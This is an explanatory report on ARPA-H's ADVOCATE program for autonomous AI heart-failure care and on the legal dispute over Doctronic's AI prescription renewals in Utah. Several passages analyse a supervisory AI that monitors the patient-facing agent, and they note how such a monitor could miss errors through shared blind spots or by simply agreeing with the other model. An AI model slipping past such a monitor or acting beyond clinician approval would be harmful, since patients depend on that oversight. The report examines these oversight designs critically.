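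A second AI system, the supervisory agent, monitors the patient's messages and the first agent's output. It estimates how urgent the case is, how uncertain the first agent's reasoning is, and what harm could come from acting or from doing nothing. It then lets the action proceed or sends the case to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory agent can stop it and switch it to a "safe mode".

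ARPA-H wants this system to replace the current practice of having a clinician approve an AI's output before it affects a patient. If a cardiologist had to approve every message and dose change, the patient-facing agent would do little to relieve the shortage of cardiologists. The developers must train the supervisory agent separately from the patient-facing one, partly to reduce the risk that the supervisory agent simply agrees with the other's output.

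The supervisory agent also has to work for any disease. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify it as a Medical Device Development Tool, a tool the FDA accepts for evaluating medical devices. Other companies could then use it to monitor their own products. Warraich expects it to be the harder of the two systems to build, because health care lacks a good way to monitor AI that keeps learning after release.

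Hospitals and clinics supply patient records, test environments and advice from clinicians. They also decide which high-risk situations require a clinician's approval. Later they run randomized trials, which ARPA-H calls Scalability Studies, comparing the agent with usual care in people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. Researchers track hospital stays, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events, and collect cost data to help Medicare and other insurers decide what to pay.

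### A patient whose weight rises overnight

Suppose a connected scale shows that a woman with heart failure has gained four pounds since yesterday. In heart failure, sudden weight gain often means the body is retaining fluid. The table applies ARPA-H's design to her case, with the medical details added for illustration.

| What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|
| The agent receives the reading and checks her drugs, recent blood pressure, and last kidney and potassium tests | The agent alone |
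| It calls her and asks about breathlessness, swelling, salty food and missed tablets | The agent alone |
| If she has chest pain or severe breathlessness, it alerts the clinical team | Clinicians take over |
| If her symptoms are mild, it proposes a higher dose of her diuretic, a drug that removes fluid | The supervisory agent checks the proposal |
| If the risk is low and the reasoning sound, it changes the prescription, tells her and records the change | The agent alone |
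| If the risk is high or the reasoning uncertain, for example because her kidney test is four months old, the case leaves the automated process | A clinician decides |
| The next morning it checks her weight again and moves her appointment forward if necessary | The agent alone |

In the fifth row, the agent changes the dose of a diuretic without human approval. Too high a dose can dehydrate the patient and harm her kidneys, and too low a dose may let fluid keep building up until she needs to be hospitalized. Her hospital could require a clinician to approve every diuretic change, so the same agent might have much more freedom in one hospital than in another.

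### Stages and targets

ARPA-H planned the program to last 39 months:

| Stage | Months | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1–12 | Teams build prototypes, and an independent evaluator starts testing them on synthetic patients in month 9 |
| 1B | 13–24 | Teams connect the agents to hospital systems and prepare their FDA applications, and the evaluator starts comparing them with cardiologists in month 21 |
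| 2 | 25–39 | Health systems run the randomized trials |

ARPA-H can drop teams after each of the first two stages. These are the main targets:

| Measure | Stage 1A | Stage 1B |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient-facing agent** | | |
| Diagnosis, treatment, empathy and reasoning | Non-inferior to cardiologists on synthetic data | Non-inferior to cardiologists with simulated patients |
| Appropriate actions, including prescriptions | Over 85% | Over 95% |
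| Appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
| **Supervisory agent** | | |
| Judging the patient-facing agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Judging urgency and risk | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| **Both agents** | | |
| Response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

"Non-inferior" means no worse than the cardiologists by more than a margin that the researchers choose in advance.

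In its targets, ARPA-H does not define a serious error or specify whether the 3% applies to each decision, each conversation or each patient. Suppose it applies to each treatment decision, and 1,000 patients each need 12 decisions a year. The agent would then make 360 serious errors. If the supervisory agent caught 95% of them, 18 would reach patients. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound decisions, clinicians would have to review 342 real errors and 582 false alarms, or 924 of the 12,000 decisions.

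The estimate of 18 depends on the supervisory agent catching serious errors as often as it catches other mistakes. This may be too optimistic, because both agents may run on language models trained on much the same text, and separate training on medical data would not necessarily remove their shared blind spots.

### The teams and the money

ARPA-H had hoped to choose teams by June 2026. It received so much interest that it decided to try language models for the initial review of submissions, according to ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews*. The awards came in September, and one of the winners, UpDoc (2026), announced its selection on September 9. ARPA-H now describes ADVOCATE as a four-year, $62.7 million program and has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year.

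| Team | Part of the program | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Patient-facing agent | A language model talks to patients and a separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions |
| Tempus AI | Patient-facing agent | The company adds continuous monitoring to its existing health app, Olivia |
| UpDoc | Patient-facing agent | A rules system built by clinicians checks every action before the agent takes it |
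| Stanford University | Supervisory agent | Simple filters and rules come first, followed by a more intensive AI audit |
| Duke University | Health systems | Five health systems and rural sites test the agents on two brands of record software |
| Kaiser Permanente | Health systems | The organization tests the agents across up to 21 medical centers |

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the independent evaluator. UpDoc can receive up to $9.2 million, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026), and Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have joined its project. Kaiser Permanente can receive up to $16 million over three years, about a quarter of the program's total budget.

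Hughes (2026) reports in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* that the three patient-facing teams will compete. But ARPA-H chose only one team, Stanford's, to build the supervisory agent, so the program has no obvious replacement if that system falls short.

At least two of the three companies do not trust a language model alone to make treatment decisions. Atman's model reads records and talks to patients, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decisions. The engine always gives the same answer for the same facts, and it records its reasons so a doctor can check them. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that a single wrong treatment adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

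This design makes mistakes easier to find, but the engine still depends on the language model to interpret what the patient says. If she says her shoes feel tight and the model does not record this as swelling, the engine will correctly apply its rules to a record that is missing a symptom.

The teams had just started work in the fall. Daniel Yazdi, a cardiologist and UpDoc's clinical product lead, was due to present the company's approach to researchers on October 23, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds October 23, 2026* (2026). If the original schedule holds, the independent evaluator will start its first tests around June 2027.

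### The route to FDA authorization

The patient-facing teams must submit an application to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, or by around September 2028. Under its published plan, Atman will consult the FDA in the first year and apply at month 12 for permission to test its unauthorized device on patients. It will then run a study at one center in "shadow mode", where the software makes recommendations but nobody acts on them. It aims to request De Novo classification by month 24.

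On this schedule, the companies apply to the FDA before the randomized trials produce results. The FDA could decide based on simulated patients, shadow-mode data and any earlier studies in patients, or it could wait for the trials. ARPA-H's deadline for the companies does not oblige the FDA to approve anything. Still, before the agent can act alone, the program requires far more testing than Utah required of Doctronic.

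Atman's choice of De Novo classification could also cause difficulty because ARPA-H's call for proposals describes the agent's functions as "high risk". If the FDA agreed, Atman would normally need premarket approval instead.

ARPA-H arranges early and frequent meetings between the teams and the FDA, and the law allows it to reimburse the FDA for work that speeds up new health technologies. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said that getting the regulatory framework right would take close collaboration between developers, clinicians and the FDA. Early advice can keep a company from spending two years collecting the wrong data. But the FDA will also help shape products that it later has to judge, and the money for that work may come partly from ARPA-H, which wants the products authorized.

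### Would it save $28 billion a year?

In January, ARPA-H predicted savings of $55 billion a year from reducing chronic cardiovascular disease. In September, it estimated that a successful program would save $28 billion a year in heart failure alone. The figures cover different groups of patients, so they do not necessarily conflict, but ARPA-H did not explain in either announcement how it calculated them.

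$28 billion a year is about $3,600 for each of the 7.7 million people with heart failure. If only half of them used the agent, it would have to save about $7,300 per user each year. If a hospital stay cost $15,000 and all the savings came from avoiding stays, the agent would have to prevent almost 1.9 million stays a year, or one for every four people with heart failure.

So the estimate seems to assume that most patients will use the agent, that better treatment will keep many of them out of the hospital, and that the agent will be cheap. The last assumption is the easiest to defend, at least for computing costs. ARPA-H wants the cost of processing a patient record to fall below five cents by the end of stage 1B. But a health system would also have to pay for the license, the connected devices and the clinicians who handle escalated cases. Patients who get better treatment will also use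 more drugs and blood tests.

The randomized trials should give a much better estimate because they will measure costs in both groups. The agent could be worth paying for even if it saves no money, provided patients live longer or feel better.

### Doctors' doubts and the program's answers

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned in response to the January announcement that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious safety concerns. When the Department of Health and Human Services asked for comments on medical AI in late 2025, the American College of Cardiology had similarly argued that the US health care system lacks the infrastructure for autonomous AI and that clinicians should remain responsible for decisions, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiology groups to Trump administration*.

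Warraich calls the agent a "clinician-extender" that will involve the clinical team when needed. His description has become slightly more cautious. In January he described an agent that could provide health care directly to patients, and in September one that could provide "certain care autonomously". The American Heart Association supported the program from the start but stressed that it does not see AI as replacing cardiologists. The association is now a partner in Duke's team.

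Shiv Goel, an internist in Texas, argues in *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) that software cannot hear the crack in a patient's voice when she says she is fine, or notice the cold sweat on her palm. ARPA-H's design includes voice and video, so the agent might pick up some of these signs, but it cannot touch her hand. This is a serious objection to replacing visits for a patient who already sees a good doctor regularly, but it has less force for one who would otherwise wait three months with nobody checking on her.

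Goel also asks who is responsible when the agent makes a mistake: the programmer, ARPA-H, the health system, or the clinician who has to explain it to the family. The Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions raised the same problem in its comments to the department. ADVOCATE's audit logs could help establish what went wrong in a particular case, but not who should pay for it. Goel wants clinicians to keep supervising high-risk agents and to be able to overrule them. Health systems in ADVOCATE can require this for cases they consider high-risk, but the program's larger aim is to make routine approval unnecessary.

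The emergency physician John Lee, who advises hospitals on their record systems, makes a more technical criticism in *The Feed* (hitdoc, 2026). He writes that many hospitals' records contain overlapping and contradictory definitions of heart conditions, and an agent has to choose one to act on. AI tools may also have written the visit notes and picked the diagnosis codes, so the supervisory agent could treat another AI's mistake as fact. Lee expects developers to be tempted by what he calls "AI grading AI", in which one language model is put on top of another.

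Lee also points out that a supervisory agent that is too strict will send clinicians more alerts than they can handle, while one that is too lenient will let dangerous decisions through. Instead of a single cutoff, he favors fixed logic that weighs risk in real time. Stanford's plan partly addresses this concern, since it applies filters and rules before the AI audit and gives a reason for each judgment that people can inspect. It does not solve the problem of bad records, so Duke and Kaiser will have to find out how often their data mislead the agents.

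### What trials have shown so far

In Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, Manesh Patel, the cardiologist who leads Duke's team, also says medical AI has "great promise but little proof".

The closest existing test of ADVOCATE's idea is a small trial called ASSIST-HF. Navarese, Leader and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure to standard care or to care guided by a generative AI assistant and delivered by staff without medical training. According to CRTonline, the patients in the AI-guided group received better drug treatment than those in the standard care group. This is encouraging for places with few cardiologists, but the trial was too small to establish safety. If 30 patients received the AI-guided care, a harm that affects one patient in 50 would more likely than not have affected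 none of them.

More research has examined remote care in general. *Remote digital intervention targeting heart failure medical therapy* (DeVore, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes the VITAL-HF trial, which tested a digital platform for starting and adjusting heart failure drugs between clinic visits. Clinicians who used the platform significantly improved their patients' drug treatment, according to *VITAL-HF Trial Demonstrates Remote Digital Intervention Safely Improves Guideline-Directed Therapy* (2025), a release from Innovaccer, which sells it. Adam DeVore, the trial's lead author, is now an investigator on Duke's ADVOCATE team. VITAL-HF supports the view that doctors can adjust these drugs without seeing the patient in person, but it does not show that an AI system could make the decisions for them.

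Other researchers are studying separate parts of the job. *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which an AI system phoned 86 outpatients every week. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the study is better evidence that such calls are feasible than that they keep people healthy. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, a trial at Mass General Brigham in Boston uses a language model to read patients' records and send their cardiology clinicians suggestions about heart failure drugs.

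People remained involved in treatment in all four studies, so none of them tested an AI system that changes doses on its own. Kaiser's ADVOCATE trial may not either. Kaiser plans to enroll about 2,500 patients, and the agent would help half of them and their doctors make treatment decisions. Kaiser says the agent would suggest treatments "with appropriate cardiologist oversight". In this form, the trial would test whether doctors do better with the agent's advice, but the woman with the four-pound weight gain would still need a cardiologist to approve her new dose.

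The trial may also be too small to detect a modest drop in hospitalizations. If 20% of the patients in routine care went to the hospital during the study, a trial with 1,250 patients in each group would probably detect a drop to 16% but miss a drop to 18%. The smaller drop would still matter across a population of 7.7 million, so Kaiser's results may need to be combined with those from Duke's sites to show whether the agent keeps patients out of the hospital.

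## The legal dispute of 2026: medical device or practice of medicine

The companies in ARPA-H's ADVOCATE program must apply for FDA authorization. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah without it, and during 2026 doctors and lawyers disagreed about whether the company needed it. If the AI is a medical device, the FDA regulates it. Doctronic says the AI is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. By December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on the question.

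### The argument for state authority

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, reports that Utah and Doctronic both place prescribing under the state laws on medical licensing. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, is a critic of the pilot. Doctronic's executives took the same position in July, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report. Their argument has roughly these steps:

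1. States decide who may practice medicine, and prescribing is part of medicine.
2. Deciding to renew a prescription is prescribing, whether a person or a computer decides.
3. Utah has allowed Doctronic's AI to make this decision.
4. The FDA regulates products and has no authority over medical practice.
5. Doctronic therefore needs Utah's permission but not the FDA's.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors medical AI, proposes in its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) that states treat sophisticated AI as a "Provider" rather than a "Device". The AI would need a state license and malpractice insurance, and patients would keep a right to human review. The idea has some appeal because a prescription renewal, much like a short appointment, consists of questions, a judgment about one patient and a decision. But Utah has not given Doctronic's AI such a license.

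### The argument for FDA authority

Critics start from the federal definition of a device:

1. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify.
2. Doctronic intends its AI to decide whether patients continue a treatment.
3. None of the exclusions that Congress wrote for software covers this use.
4. A state cannot waive federal law.
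5. Doctronic therefore needs FDA authorization, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirement.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits, so the two can hardly dispute that federal law still applies.

They could dispute what the AI is for. Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the agreement, describes renewals as "repetitive administrative tasks", and Congress did exclude some administrative software from the definition of a device. But the proposal also describes a medical assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", and in January the Utah Department of Commerce announced that the AI could "legally participate in medical decision-making". The last two descriptions support the critics, because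 the FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends its product to do.

A state and the FDA can both regulate the same activity, but the argument for state authority also depends on there being only one regulator. A surgeon who uses a laser is practicing medicine under a state license, and the laser's manufacturer still needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Similarly, renewing a prescription can be medical practice while the software that does it is a device.

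The definition of a device has no exception for products that act without a practitioner, so Doctronic would need a court or Congress to create one. Congress wrote the device law for tools that practitioners use, and Doctronic could reasonably object to applying this old law to a new kind of product. A laser, for example, does not decide whether to operate. Some lawyers also doubt the FDA's authority over products that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's report on the agency's discussion paper.

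### Does the exclusion for decision software apply?

The exclusion for clinical decision support software is the most plausible way for Doctronic to avoid FDA review. The software must meet all four of the criteria described in the section on the January guidance. The result depends on whether a physician approves the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy:

| Criterion | A physician approves first | The AI sends the renewal itself |
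|---|---|---|
| Does not analyze medical images or signals | Probably met | Probably met |
| Uses medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a professional's decision | Arguable | Not met |
| Lets the professional review the basis | Depends on what the physician sees | Not met |

The AI should have little difficulty meeting the data criteria. It analyzes a photograph only to read the printed label on a pill bottle, and its other inputs are a medication history and the patient's answers.

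In phase one, the AI gives its recommendation to a physician, who can approve or refuse it. The recommendation is usually a single option: renew this drug at this dose. The FDA overlooks a single recommendation only if no other option is clinically appropriate. If a patient on lisinopril is overdue for a blood test, a doctor could reasonably renew for 90 days, renew for 30 days and order the test, or ask for the test first. Doctronic could not easily argue that only one of these is appropriate.

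The physician must also be able to check the AI's reasons. Doctronic logs every decision point, so it could show the physician which answers and guidelines led to the recommendation. The agreement does not specify what appears on the physician's screen. The FDA recommends that software flag missing information, so the screen should show that the AI did not receive any laboratory results.

The FDA could also look separately at the conversation with the patient. Asking about side effects and passing the answers to a physician fits the exclusion fairly well, but the exclusion doesn't cover recommendations to patients, such as advice to stop taking a drug.

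Some critics of the FDA would object to regulating even this phase. AEI's *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, written about an earlier version of the FDA's policy, warns that if software is classified as a device because clinicians are likely to accept its analysis in full, the FDA could regulate nearly any AI tool built into a medical record system. That concern has some merit while a physician makes the decision.

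Once the AI sends renewals itself, no professional receives a recommendation before the decision, and a later review does not change that. Doctronic might argue that the pharmacist is the professional whose decision the software supports, but the pharmacist receives a prescription to fill, labeled as AI-generated, and the agreement does not require Doctronic to send the reasons for it along with the prescription.

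Doctronic therefore has a fair argument for exclusion, or at least for enforcement discretion, in phase one, but a very weak one in the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

### "Licensed by law"

Even if the AI is not a device, a second federal rule requires the prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law". Federal law treats a drug as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a valid prescription, so the rule creates a risk for pharmacies as well as for Doctronic.

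Phase one raises no problem, because a licensed physician authorizes every renewal. For autonomous renewals, Doctronic could argue either that Utah has in effect licensed the AI or that the named physician is the prescriber.

The first argument is weak because DOPL's promise not to punish unlicensed practice is not a license. Doctronic itself tells patients that the state's authorization "is not a permanent license or approval of the service". The best counterargument is that federal law leaves licensing to the states, so Utah may choose an unusual form of permission. A court would then have to decide whether a temporary contract with one company is enough.

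The better argument is that the physician prescribes. According to Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, a licensed physician is the named prescriber "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The AI acts under the physician's protocol, and each renewal counts as that physician's practice of medicine. Clinics already use protocols to let pharmacists renew prescriptions without asking a physician each time.

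Those pharmacists, however, have their own licenses. The agreement also describes the arrangement differently from the terms. Under it, the company authorizes the renewal using its AI, and the physician's role may consist "solely" of being named. A court could doubt that a prescription comes from a doctor who does not know the patient exists.

States allow some dispensing without a new prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a Utah pharmacist can give a patient an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization. The limit is 30 days' supply or the amount last dispensed, and most states have similar rules. This makes federal officials less likely to insist on a strict reading for a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets. But a licensed pharmacist decides in those cases, and the exception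 is meant for emergencies.

Doctronic's two legal positions are also hard to combine. If the physician practices medicine and the AI only carries out a protocol, the AI looks like the kind of tool device law covers. If the AI itself practices medicine, it needs to qualify as a licensed practitioner.

### The Healthy Technology Act

The Healthy Technology Act would change the prescriber rule. The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), introduced in the House on January 7, 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner "licensed by law". The text in ETO AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) sets two conditions:

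- The AI has authorization "pursuant to a statute of the State involved" to prescribe the drug in question.
- The FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the AI under its device rules or its emergency powers.

Doctronic would not qualify today, because it has no FDA authorization. It might also fail the first condition, because its permission to renew particular drugs comes from a regulatory mitigation agreement that Utah's AI law allows the state to sign, not from the law itself. Enforcement discretion would not count as FDA authorization. If Doctronic persuaded the FDA that its AI was not a device, it would have no obvious way to obtain the authorization that the bill requires.

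Bressman argues that the bill shows the law is "at minimum, unsettled" until Congress acts. This is right, but the bill is limited evidence of what current law means. Its official purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, which might suggest either that AI already can or that it cannot. A bill that Congress has not passed is also little help to a court in deciding what an earlier Congress intended. The bill does show that its sponsor expected an AI prescriber to need both state and federal permission.

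The bill has not left the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### What the FDA has said and done

In early 2026, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and said the issue was outside its purview, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The firm adds that the FDA has previously deferred to the states on conduct that state law authorizes. A formal FDA position to this effect would strongly support Doctronic, but a refusal to comment is not a legal determination. The FDA's response also fits poorly with the guidance it published in the same month as Utah's announcement.

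In April, Bressman wrote that Doctronic said it had not communicated with the FDA, although this might soon change. In July, the company's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded Doctronic, said, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side."

The FDA told the Associated Press in July that it had not authorized any AI chatbots, and a spokesperson said the agency was "committed to encouraging medical innovation" while keeping safety central. Doctronic's AI therefore had no FDA authorization at that time. The statement does not settle whether the AI needed authorization, because the FDA does not authorize products that are not devices.

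The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI did not settle the matter. In its response to the paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which generally wants lighter regulation, described generative AI medical devices as ranging from information tools to "systems that can initiate clinical orders". A prescription renewal is a clinical order, so if the FDA adopts this description in future guidance, Doctronic will find it harder to argue that its AI is not a device.

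As of early December 2026, the FDA had taken no publicly known action against the pilot. This inaction protects Doctronic less than a formal policy of enforcement discretion would, such as the one for wellness products, because the FDA has published no conditions that Doctronic could meet and a new commissioner could act without withdrawing any policy. Still, it allows the pilot to continue. Only the federal government can enforce the device law directly, so a patient or a rival company cannot sue Doctronic simply for selling an unauthorized device.

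A lawsuit over an injury could still bring the question before a judge. The federal government's December 2025 order on state AI laws adds some uncertainty, but Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the order does not repeal state authority over medical practice. The firm thinks federal officials may see the pilot as consistent with their support for innovation.

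### Who answers for a harmful renewal?

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril has high potassium and doesn't know it. The AI asks whether she has had her blood test, she says yes, and it renews the prescription without a physician's approval. Her potassium keeps rising, and she ends up in the hospital.

She could sue the named physician for malpractice. She would have to show that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the accepted standard and caused her injury. DOPL's promise would not prevent the suit, because it covers professional discipline, not lawsuits. Doctronic's current terms would help her show the duty of care, because they recognize a physician-patient relationship between her and the physician.

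The standard of care is harder to settle. The physician never saw the patient's case, so the patient's lawyer might argue that no careful doctor would lend his name to a system that renews lisinopril without checking potassium results. The defense could answer that many doctors do much the same, and cite the Mayo Clinic study.

The patient could also sue Doctronic for designing or running the system negligently. The agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. She did not sign the agreement, so the clause may help her as evidence without giving her a separate right to sue.

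The dispute over whether the AI is a medical device also affects liability. If a court treats the AI as a product, an injured patient might bring a product liability claim and argue that a safer design was available, such as one that retrieves laboratory results. If the court treats the renewal as medical care, it would compare the decision to renew with what a careful clinician would have done.

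The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, thinks it is unclear whether an AI's developer would be too. She explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the matter, largely because few people have brought such claims.

Doctronic's malpractice insurance for its AI makes an injured patient more likely to receive money, but it does not determine who is at fault. Sheppard Mullin suggests that the policy may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. The firm still considers the rules for AI malpractice unsettled and advises providers to check their own exposure.

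### The disclaimers and the damages cap

In its original terms, written for a free chat service, Doctronic (2024) told users that it "does not practice medicine" and was "frequently incorrect". Such warnings make much more sense for a service that only helps people prepare to see a doctor than for one that renews prescriptions.

Mello raised this problem in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. According to a Stanford summary of her article, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the terms disclaimed liability for the system, which left it unclear who was accountable for errors.

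The state's AI office reached a similar conclusion in its May 6 memorandum. In the terms in force at the time, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor-patient relationship, and limited damages to the greater of $200 or the fees paid over six months. If a court had enforced that limit, a patient who had paid for two $4 renewals and then faced a $15,000 hospital bill could have recovered at most $200.

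The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that the AI was, in practice, exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed several changes, and Doctronic has since made most of them:

| The state's proposal in May | The current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|
| Remove the malpractice disclaimer and do not replace it | The disclaimer is gone |
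| Delete the denial of a doctor-patient relationship | The patient has a relationship with the named physician |
| Stop applying the $200 damages cap | The $200 cap no longer applies, but the limits of the insurance policy do |
| Revise related disclaimers | The main disclaimers cover only the free AI tool |

Doctronic had already made the central changes in an earlier revision of the terms. Neither version gives a date for them.

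The new limit is far better for patients than $200, but its size is unknown because the terms do not state how much insurance the company has. The terms also cap Doctronic's "aggregate liability" for renewal claims at the policy limits, which could mean the limit for each patient or for all patients together. Suppose the limit is $1 million and a software error injures five people, each with losses of $500,000. All five could recover in full if the limit applies to each patient, but they would share $1 million, or $200,000 each, if it applies to all of them together. This difference matters more for an AI than for a single doctor because the same error can affect many patients before anyone notices it.

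Doctronic's terms still exclude punitive damages and indirect losses, as far as the law allows. Patients must first try to settle a dispute informally, then take most claims to private arbitration instead of court, and they cannot join a class action. They can opt out of the arbitration requirement and the class action ban, but only by sending written notice within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, which may be well before they have any reason to complain. The state's memorandum did not ask Doctronic to change the arbitration clause. If patients bring their claims to private arbitrators, courts will have fewer chances to answer the question that Mello describes.

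The patient's honesty could also become an issue. Doctronic no longer requires patients to cover its costs from claims over renewals, unless the claim arises from information they knew was false or materially incomplete, or from a material breach of the terms. Someone who forgets to mention a potassium supplement has not knowingly given incomplete information. But because the AI relies heavily on patients' answers, the company would have an obvious reason to examine what the patient remembered and when.

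### Should the law treat AI like a doctor?

Bressman agrees with Doctronic on one point, that generative AI resembles a practitioner more than a traditional device. The FDA can test a program that reads one type of scan because its task is limited. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and counsel patients, and no fixed set of tests covers everything it might do.

Bressman draws a different conclusion from this resemblance. Doctors need years of education, supervised training and standardized exams to get a license. Utah let the AI prescribe without comparable requirements, and he told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given a medical license to something that is not human. He argues that the state should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch.

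Bressman draws a comparison with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed large differences in the quality of medical schools and led to common standards for training. States still issue the licenses, but national bodies accredit the schools and write the exams. He fears that AI companies will instead choose their own benchmarks, persuade states one at a time and study performance later. He would not accept a good exam score as sufficient evidence, because a model can pass and still invent facts, agree too readily with patients or give different answers to the same question.

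Before Utah announced its pilot, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) had proposed licensing AI models as an alternative. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, a developer would obtain a license for its model, and the licensing authority would set a minimum level of performance and define what the model may do. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes "digital boards" that would receive complaints and could put a model on probation, require a fix or revoke its license.

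Under the proposal, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for a model with a restricted license, and liability would move to the developer as the model gained autonomy. In Utah, the physician would be liable in phase one and Doctronic would be liable for autonomous renewals. This seems fairer than the current arrangement, in which a physician remains the responsible practitioner for decisions he or she may never see.

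An authority that licensed AI would have to decide which updates require a new test, because a company can replace its model overnight, while a doctor's knowledge changes gradually. Utah's permission covers only renewals of listed drugs, so requiring the equivalent of a medical education would be excessive. A more proportionate test would use several thousand past renewal requests, including some that a careful doctor would refuse. Utah could have required one before the first patient used the service.

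Mello is less critical of Utah than Bressman is. She considers the physician review of the first 250 patients, the escalation rules and the limits on data use to be meaningful safeguards, and she told Marketplace that most of the drugs are low-risk. But she shares his concern about the lack of evidence before launch, and in March she found no plan for an independent evaluation.

She also identifies a harm that neither device law nor malpractice law addresses well. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, where they can check on other problems and offer preventive care. If the AI correctly renews a man's blood pressure prescription and he therefore misses a visit at which his doctor would have suggested a cancer screening, the AI has made no error and he probably has no claim against anyone.

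## April and May 2026: the medical board's objection and the state's changes

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board advises the state's licensing division, DOPL, on physicians and physician assistants. The state refused the next day. About two weeks later, its AI office proposed stricter rules for several drugs on the formulary and a new policy on patients' medical records.

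### The letter of April 20

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a clinical decision. Whoever makes it has to check that the dose is still right, the drug still works, and no side effect, new illness or new medicine has made the drug unsafe. Patients who keep renewing without this check may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It wanted people with medical training to review all such proposals in advance, and it accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients. The board still supported the legislature's instruction to explore medical AI and offered to help.

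The board dated the agreement to January 6, the day the state announced it, but the parties had signed it in October. That left the state at least five weeks to tell the board before the December launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had attached to the contract a proposal in which Doctronic promised to share its performance benchmark results with "the state medical board". This did not oblige anyone to consult the board before the launch, but the board could hardly ask for the results without knowing about the contract.

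Some press accounts misreport small details of the letter. The Associated Press story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in July dates the letter to March, perhaps because Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, spoke to the board that month. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) calls the 11 signers doctors, but they were eight physicians and three physician assistants. The three members who did not sign were a physician and the board's two public representatives.

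Doctronic's AI asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses at each renewal, which weakens the clinical argument. Judging by the Mayo Clinic figures, many patients get less than this from their own doctors.

In May, the board's chair, Alan Smith, made the better argument that the AI's judgment can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients may leave out part of their history, on purpose or by accident (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

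### Why the state refused

Mark Steinagel, DOPL's director, and Boyd signed the Utah Department of Commerce's reply on the evening of April 21. Their main reason for refusing was that the pilot was still in phase one, when a physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In their view, the program was therefore already safe and met the standard of care. They added that OAIP received detailed monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

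This is a good reason not to treat the pilot as an emergency, but only during phase one. The board was mainly worried about a system designed to renew prescriptions without prior approval. The state answered that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate consistent safety, but it did not offer to let the board decide whether Doctronic had done so. Even in phase one, the review is limited because the agreement does not require Doctronic to give the reviewing physician any more information than the AI has. A blood test result that is unavailable to the AI may therefore be missing from the physician's screen too.

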